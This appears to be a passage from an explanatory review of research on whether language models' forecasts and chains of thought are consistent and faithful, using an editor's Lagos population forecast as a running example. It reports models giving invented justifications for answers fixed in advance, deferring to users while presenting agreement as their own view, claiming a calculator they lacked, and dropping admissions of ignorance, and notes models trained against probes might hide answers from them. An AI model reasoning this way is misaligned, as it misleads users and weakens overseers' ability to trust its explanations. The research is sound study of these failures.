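Forecasts produced far more contradictions. The table shows how often two OpenAI models' forecasts were strong violations, which score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

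| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast of the 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chances of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A fit together | 68.6% | 58.8% |

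Some contradictions come from chance variation between runs, which can also be used to measure confidence. When Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same question four times, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Both models are now very old, but GPT-4 did much better than the other model on the simple checks and only slightly better on Bayes' rule, so harder checks may keep finding errors after a model learns to pass the easy ones.

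### Scoring contradictions between forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the forecasting test to ten checks. Here are three of them applied to Lagos and Tokyo, with invented probabilities.

| Check | Questions | Model's answers | What logic requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will Lagos overtake Tokyo before 2060? Will it fail to do so? | 60%, 55% | A total of 100% |
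| Consequence | Will Lagos overtake Tokyo before 2060? Before 2070? | 60%, 45% | The second figure at least as high as the first |
| Conditional probability | Will Tokyo fall below 30 million before 2060? If it does, will Lagos overtake it before 2060? Will both happen? | 50%, 70%, 20% | 50% × 70% = 35% for both |

The model fails all three. The editor has to ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer can adjust the next one to match.

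Paleka and colleagues needed a common unit for failures of such different kinds, and they chose profit. Imagine that the model has to trade bets at its own probabilities. A trader sells it a ticket that pays €1 if Lagos overtakes Tokyo before 2060, for 60 cents, and a ticket that pays €1 if Lagos doesn't, for 55 cents. He collects €1.15 and pays out exactly €1 whatever happens. In a real market the prices would move as he traded, so the researchers calculate the largest profit he could guarantee when they do. If *p* is the model's probability that an event will happen and *q* its probability that the event will not, the score is

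−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The score is 0 when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 60% and 55% it is about 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and 50% and 60% score roughly 0.01. The same calculation also gives a consistent pair of probabilities to replace the originals. For 60% and 55%, the replacements are 53% and 47%.

By that standard o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks. It failed 41% of the conditional checks on one set of questions and 66% on another. It did better on consequence checks like the one with 2060 and 2070, failing 27% and 18% of them.

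### How far consistency predicts accuracy

These scores would be of little use if consistent forecasters were no more accurate than contradictory ones. To check, Paleka and colleagues also tested their forecasters on events with known outcomes from the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

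The table shows the correlation between the profit-based inconsistency score and the Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
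| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to do better on every measure, which explains part of the link between the checks and accuracy. The models' error rates on a general exam, MMLU, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on one set of questions and 0.38 on the other. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only a little better than the exam did, but the conditional probability check alone predicted it much better on both sets. However, the researchers tested forecasters built on only eight models, and when the best of ten checks is picked out, its result will be partly due to luck.

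The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so the editor can't use them to judge whether one particular forecast is right. A model that gives 95% for "before 2060", 5% for the opposite and 97% for "before 2070" passes the first two checks in the Lagos table, and so does a model that gives 3%, 97% and 5%. The first model's answers fit the OECD group's figure for Lagos and the second's fit the UN's, but logic alone can't show which is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything also passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

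The evidence also covers only short periods. Paleka and colleagues used questions that resolved within months, and they could only suppose that the relationship holds over longer periods. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which is still decades before 2060.

### Arguing for the same answer to opposite questions

Comparing probabilities shows that a model's answers contradict each other, but not how the model reached them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning as well. Without planting hints or editing any text, they asked models questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y larger than X?" The questions covered 29 kinds of fact, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the positions of towns, and the researchers chose fairly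 obscure examples.

Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and it also answered yes to the reverse. Each chain of thought looks fine on its own, but the page estimates for *The Great Hunt* changed with the question. The model gave it more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question and about 600 in all ten answers to the second, while putting *House of Leaves* at about 700 both times.

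Other models kept the facts the same between questions but changed the standard they used to judge them. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered no, correctly explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no 63% of the time, often explaining that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

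The researchers collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the model also leaned towards that answer across the whole group of similar questions. They defined these conditions in terms of correct answers, but for opposite questions the result doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The test would therefore work on forecasts too.

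| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of those models' unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so most were not due to chance.

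#### Why the rates fell

Earlier versions of the study reported much higher rates for the same models, from 3.2% to 19.6%, because many of the questions were ambiguous. A model could give the same answer to both questions in a pair without contradicting itself. Over five rounds, Arcuschin and colleagues read samples by hand and tightened an automatic filter, which lowered the rates to between 0.04% and 13.5%. One of them then judged a random sample without knowing the filter's results and found about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous.

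That 2% is higher than the best models' failure rates. An ambiguous pair counts as a failure only if the model also answers it in a lopsided way, so ambiguity may not account for all of these models' failures, but it could account for many. One of the paper's own examples is ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the city of Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and also that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida, and sources give Mérida an area of either 27 or 59 square kilometres, depending on the boundary. The model still chose whichever boundary allowed it to say yes. Ambiguity at this level can't explain a failure rate of 13%, but it could explain the difference between 0.04% and 0.37%, so that difference means little.

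The Lagos question has the same problem and a second one. If the editor doesn't say what counts as the city, a model can use the OECD group's definition of Lagos in one answer and the UN's in the next. She also can't test consistency just by swapping the names. Tokyo is already larger than Lagos, so a model may correctly answer yes both to the original question and to "Will Tokyo have more inhabitants than Lagos at some time before 2060?" Both questions should ask which city will be larger in 2060 itself and should define a city the same way.

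#### Patchy recall

Faulty recall, as well as rationalisation, could cause these contradictions. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason from those facts without rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of the pairs had altered facts but the same argument, which is what faulty recall would produce. A median of 18% had the same facts but a different argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

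One case suggests that the two causes can work together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered yes 25 out of 25 times when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and 23 out of 25 times when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it had no reliable date for *Puratchikkaaran*. When researchers asked for that date directly, the model without thinking replied that it had no specific information, and with thinking it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. If it had simply guessed a year each time, the guesses should have fallen on both sides of 1999 whichever way the question was asked, but they nearly always fell on the side that made the answer yes. The model expressed some doubt in about a third of its thinking texts and in none of its final answers.

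Whether the model failed to recall the real growth rate or chose a convenient one matters less to the editor than to researchers. Either way, a rate that changes with the wording of the question is no basis for a forecast.

#### More thinking and fewer admissions of ignorance

Both the 2026 version of the study and an earlier one report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can become less faithful when given a larger thinking budget. With up to 1,024 tokens, the model gave at least one "unknown" answer to 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, it did so for 6.5%. The researchers read some of the cases and found that the model had invented grounds for a yes or a no in the longer chains, where it had declined to answer in the shorter ones. About 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the larger budget had produced at least one "unknown" at the smaller one.

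Longer thinking may have helped the model recall facts it did know, so the fall from 27.1% to 6.5% does not by itself show that it was making things up. The rate of unfaithful pairs rose only from 0.04% to 0.25%. Still, an editor who turns up the thinking setting for a hard question may no longer be told that the model does not know, when that is the answer she most needs.

Explicitly allowing models to decline helped some of them. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test and allowed "N/A" whenever neither yes nor no was clearly right. The rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely changed for GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, from 1.84% to 2.01%.

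### Guesses that look like proofs

A model can also contradict itself about a single step of its reasoning, relying on it in one conversation and rejecting it in another. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this in solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. They took 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer. A judge model then identified the steps each written argument depended on and flagged solutions in which any of these steps was clearly illogical but presented as sound. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

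One problem is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found a solution for *n* = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which did not work, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* greater than 1, though it had shown no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model judged this step to be obviously invalid, although the answer, *n* = 1, happens to be right.

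These shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% normally. Shortcuts also appeared in problems from the 2024 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended, so covering for memorised answers does not explain all of them. In each of three pairs of models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the thinking model took fewer shortcuts than its ordinary counterpart.

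The answers in this experiment were known to be correct, so the false rigour did no harm, but with an unverifiable claim it may be the only thing that persuades the reader. The editor can use the second half of the test by pasting one step of the Lagos chain into a new conversation and asking whether it follows from the steps before it. This works better with a strong model. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified their own bad steps, but a weaker model may miss the error in both conversations.

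### Predicting the model's answers to variants

If a chain of thought correctly describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to slightly different questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation, and it doesn't require knowing the true answers. The Lagos chain applies 3% growth to a population of 17 million. A reader relying on it would expect the model to answer yes to "Will Lagos have more than 30 million inhabitants in 2050?" and no to "If Lagos grew by only 1% a year, would it overtake Tokyo before 2060?" If the model answers otherwise, the chain has left out or misdescribed something important about how the model decides.

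*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines two qualities that an explanation needs for this purpose. It should be general, meaning it reveals how the model will reason about new questions, and precise, meaning the predictions it leads to are correct. For some variants of a question, the explanation supports no prediction. The Lagos chain, for example, does not mention Delhi, so a wrong guess about what the model thinks about Lagos and Delhi doesn't show whether the chain is faithful.

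#### How much explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

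score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

As a hypothetical example, if the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

The tested models scored between 11% and 37%, and the conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Mayne and colleagues reasonably consider this good news, since purely invented explanations would not help at all. They also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with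 their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, so a writer with no access to their internal workings could provide nearly nine tenths of the benefit by giving a sensible argument for the answer.

In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, all five predictors made a wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6.0%, and most on predicting diabetes, with 42.8%.

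Mayne and colleagues also criticise tests that depend on catching models in errors, including the one by Arcuschin and colleagues, because such errors become rare as models improve. The low rates for the better models support this criticism. It applies less to questions that no model can answer from knowledge, because even a very capable model has to fill gaps in what it knows.

Results on open-ended questions are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended answers. Explanations from two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not help the predictors when the models had not been trained to explain themselves. After that training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models now stated confidently and in detail what would have changed their behaviour and were often wrong.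 The predictors in both studies were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment that also included human users, who made predictions before and after seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues summarise its results as positive.

#### Rewarding predictable reasoning

Hase and Potts built a training method on this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and have a second model read the chain of thought and predict what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain until the second model predicts correctly, for example by stating that it followed the user's opinion. They then train the first model to make the rewritten chain more likely and the original less likely.

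The gains were large for cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and adds that she thinks it was fine. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion in its chain of thought but presented its agreement as its own moral judgement. After training, it first argued in its chain of thought that she was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her anyway. Training made the model's deference visible without reducing it, which is enough for a reader to discount the answer.

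Predictions about ordinary variants, such as the same question about different things, improved by only about 2 points, and they did not improve at all on general knowledge questions. The benefit for cues was mostly limited to those in favour of an answer, for which the overall detection score rose from 34% to 72%. For cues against an answer, it rose from 53% to 57%. Training on cues also did not help with ordinary variants. If a model were trained this way, its output might disclose to the editor that it had deferred to her demographer, but its account of growth rates would not be a better guide to its other forecasts.

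### Training models to be consistent

If contradictions reveal errors, developers could train models to avoid them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it cannot penalise a model for saying yes to two opposite questions when each answer looks reasonable alone. Pres and colleagues propose adding a second term:

total = ordinary training score + λ × average consistency of related answers.

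Consistency is 0 for a set of answers that fit together and −1 for a set that does not, and λ sets how much it counts. This second term suits unverifiable claims because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Without the first term, however, a model could get a perfect score by giving the same empty answer to every question.

Results so far are mixed on whether consistency learned on one kind of question carries over to others. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training a model to resist one type of bias also reduced eight others. In the forecasting studies, improvements did not reliably carry over. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write the negated question and answer it together with the original. This cut strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule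 from 58.8% to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and replaced contradictory probabilities with consistent ones, for example changing 60% and 55%, which should sum to 100%, to 53% and 47%. It became more consistent on the checks used to make these corrections, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to raise them without forecasting any better. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was observed in models that had not been trained to pass these checks, and it may weaken in models that have. Consistency training also risks making other faults worse. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it increased a model's tendency to agree with users.

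The editor is therefore better off with a check that a developer is unlikely to have used. She could ask in separate conversations how many people will live in Lagos in 2060 and how many in Tokyo, defining a city the same way each time, and compare the two figures with the model's yes. If the model answers 18 million for Lagos and 30 million for Tokyo, its yes did not come from any population estimate that it gives consistently.

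## Looking inside the model for an answer fixed before the reasoning

All the tests so far use only what a model writes. If the model's "yes" about Lagos was fixed before it wrote step 1, its internal activity at that point may show this even when the text does not. Researchers who have a model's weights can record that activity and compare it with the text.

### Activations, probes, steering and attribution graphs

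When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each layer produces 2,560 activations for every token. They contain what the model has computed so far, in a form that nobody can read directly.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. To build one for yes-or-no questions, a researcher records the activations on several hundred questions just before the model starts to reason, then sorts them by the answer the model went on to give. If *μ*_yes and *μ*_no are the averages of the two groups, the simplest probe is their difference,

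*w* = *μ*_yes − *μ*_no.

The more closely the activations on a new question align with *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contained information about the answer before the model had written any reasons. The model may not have used that information, though.

Steering tests whether the direction *w* influences the model's answer. The researcher adds a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes, then checks whether this turns a no into a yes more often than an equally large random change does. The new chain of thought also shows what reasons the model writes for an answer that the researcher chose.

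An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at a particular word. To make these graphs, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Because the copy is imperfect, a graph is a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested this one by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. In a chain of thought, a graph can show whether the model calculated a number or derived it from the answer the number is supposed to support.

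### Answers that a probe can read before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activations of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They took the activations at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model's own text. The score in the table is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracies are averages over the five models.

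| Question | Probe score, lowest to highest model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 69% | 78% |

The probes did worst on logic, where a model has to combine several premises. They did well on the sports questions, even though reasoning helped almost as much there as it did on logic. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's answers even when a probe can usually predict them in advance.

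An early answer isn't necessarily firm, either. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading argument, the models changed their answers much more often. On the anachronism questions, Qwen 2.5 7B changed 6% of its answers without a chain and 78% with a misleading one, although the probe had predicted its normal answers perfectly. The model evidently leaned strongly toward its answers, but a contrary argument could still change them.

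The probe may also be detecting a property of the question instead of a decision by the model. In one test sentence, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, which is impossible whatever the model later answers. Cox and colleagues think their probes mostly detect general concepts like "impossible", from which the answer follows. For the atlas editor's question, the equivalent might be an association between Lagos and explosive growth. A hint test would miss that influence, but a probe might detect it before the model starts writing.

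### Reasons for an answer that someone else chose

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards wrong answers and read the reasoning the models gave for them. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When it was steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

GPT-5-mini sorted the steered chains by whether their premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In a sample of 200, it classified 47 as having a false premise that supported the answer, and 40 as having true premises that did not support it. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Another 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, partly because strong steering makes a model incoherent, so the proportions are weak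 evidence about normal use.

The false premises are more worrying than the contradictions for someone who cannot check the answer. An attentive reader will notice when a conclusion contradicts the sentence before it, but she may accept a false premise if she doesn't know the subject. One model, steered to approve of "telling on people", wrote that this is another name for whistleblowing and that people generally commend it. She could just as easily accept a growth rate of 3% for Lagos.

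The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. It also had little effect on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested, and the probes were much weaker on that model for everything except anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model works out more of its answer in the chain of thought. The clearest evidence for answers fixed before the reasoning therefore comes from small models without training in long reasoning.

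### Comparing a probe with someone who reads the text

Large reasoning models can also settle early. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in a truncation test.
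- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had committed to, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

The usual simple probe, which reads one token at a time, did hardly better than chance. The researchers instead used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to weight, because the information about the answer can be anywhere in a long chain.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model is writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Their performativity rate compares how quickly the two methods improve. They divide the chain into steps of 5% of its length, measure how steeply each method's accuracy rises at each step, and average the difference between the slopes:

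performativity rate = |rise in probe accuracy − rise in reader accuracy|.

In an invented example, the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 80% to 100% over the whole chain, and the reader's climbs steadily from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A rate near 0 means both accuracies improve at the same pace over the chain.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Immediate answer against reader |
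|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions (mostly recall) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, exam questions (mostly recall) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard science questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was largely performative on recall questions but hardly at all on graduate-level science questions. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on the science questions is more than half its rate on recall. The rate also does not capture a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score 0. On the science questions, the probe was somewhat ahead.

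One recall question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer based on Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

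Studies disagree about what makes a model settle on an answer early. Scalena and colleagues cut chains of thought sentence by sentence and found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the questions. However, they had left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

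Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found large differences between sets of questions and no clear difference between the four main models. They tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The activations and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps, and in 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing. They also found less agreement where reasoning improved accuracy more, which is hard to reconcile with the science results from DeepSeek-R1. Their measure may partly explain the conflict, because it treats the text as having reached the answer as soon as the right words appear, even if the model is only listing them among the possibilities. It also requires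 knowing the correct answer, so it could not be used unchanged on a forecast for 2060.

Developers can use a probe during training to discourage performative reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) reports that one such method reduced the performative share of reasoning about programming problems from 26.7% to 7.6%. On the final test, the model solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21.4% under ordinary training. A model trained against a probe might also learn to encode the answer where that probe can't detect it, much as Google's model learned to mention its shortcuts less.

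### Whether backtracking reflects real doubt

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider or have just realised something. These remarks would be useless as signs of uncertainty if models made them just as often when their answer was already settled.

Boppana and colleagues compared 215 DeepSeek-R1 chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout with 307 in which it did not. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in the high-confidence chains and 4.5% in the others, so they tend to accompany real uncertainty or a real change in the answer. In their summary, the researchers make the stronger claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one does not support that.

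The link is even weaker for individual sentences. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This was not true on science questions, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. The results also changed when the researchers used a different number of steps.

This partly fits the finding by Scalena and colleagues that rechecking after the answer has settled rarely changes it. Before that point, the models they studied sometimes held one answer with confidence and then replaced it with another. Chains with such a change were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. So if the model writes "wait, Tokyo is shrinking too" in the middle of the Lagos chain, the editor has only weak evidence that its answer was still open at that point. The evidence is even weaker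 if the model writes this after stating its conclusion.

### The final answer or the next word

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the next word. Just before a model writes "Tokyo", its activations must contain the information needed to write it, even if the sentence goes on to reject that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two possibilities by training two probes at the same places in the text, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and one to predict its final answer.

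The first tests used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a candidate that it would later reject, the first probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. The second probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point and 86% one token before it.

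In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. Activations can therefore strongly influence the text with little effect on the conclusion.

The result was different when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with its thinking mode on. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. The model, questions and type of probe had all changed, so Han, Kim and Jeon can't say which change made the difference. Early answers seem to be real in some settings, but a researcher who reports one should check whether the probe is just predicting the next word.

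Qwen3-8B got 102 of the exam questions wrong. On those, the probe's output matched the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe predicted the model's eventual answer but gave no sign that the correct one was represented inside the model.

### Detecting an answer that followed a hint

Researchers can also use probes to look for a particular influence on an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a tag marking one option as correct. A model that gives the hinted answer may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen that answer anyway. Chains that don't mention the hint can look alike in both cases, so the researchers trained probes to tell the cases apart, using only chains that didn't name an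 expert or tag.

They compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which received the question, the whole chain of thought, the answer and a description of the hint.

| When the probe read the activations | Result against GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|
| Before the model wrote any reasoning | About as good |
| After the model finished its reasoning | Better, though only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B |

A probe given no reasoning could thus do about as well as a model given all of it. The probes achieved AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 when predicting in advance which answers would change, including cases where the model would ignore the hint. These scores are well above chance, but too low to rely on for a single answer.

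GPT-5-nano is a small model, so this comparison does not show that probes outperform the best models at reading the reasoning. In METR's experiment, o3 detected nearly all the borrowed answers from the text, at least in mathematics.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. In one example with Qwen-3-8B, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the chain, close to chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The low accuracy in the middle may partly reflect a limit of the probe, which read only one token at a time, while the model could still attend to the hint in the prompt.

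A probe of this kind would show whether the demographer's opinion changed the answer or the model would have said yes without it. The editor's own small hint test gives her much the same information. The probe would be more useful where nobody can rerun the question, or where thousands of answers need checking. Mirtaheri and Belkin say their results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

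### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Probes can indicate that a hint affected an answer, and an attribution graph can sometimes show how. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot calculate that cosine itself. The user in the prompt said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer. The features for 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 together produced 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model became less likely to write 0.8. Whenever they changed the suggested answer, the model produced steps that led to the new one.

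They compared this with a problem Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku used the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the right result whatever answer the user suggested. In a third case, Haiku had to find the cosine without a suggested answer and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of any calculation, although the method could have missed one.

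The Lagos chain could have arisen the same way as the 0.8. Lagos has to grow by at least 2.4% a year to go from 17 million people to more than 31 million in 25 years. A model working backwards from "yes" could pick 3% because it is a round number above 2.4%. The arithmetic in step 3 would then be correct, and a dependence test would not show that the answer had determined the rate.

No one has shown that this happens with population forecasts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common they are. They also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these problems. Finding an unsuspected influence on a long forecast would be much harder.

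### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

The same study suggests one reason a model may answer when it should decline. When Haiku talks with a user, a group of features that make it say it cannot answer appears to be active by default. Features that respond to familiar people and subjects suppress this group.

Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random. They had to make changes that were large compared with normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

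However, recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one he had not written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

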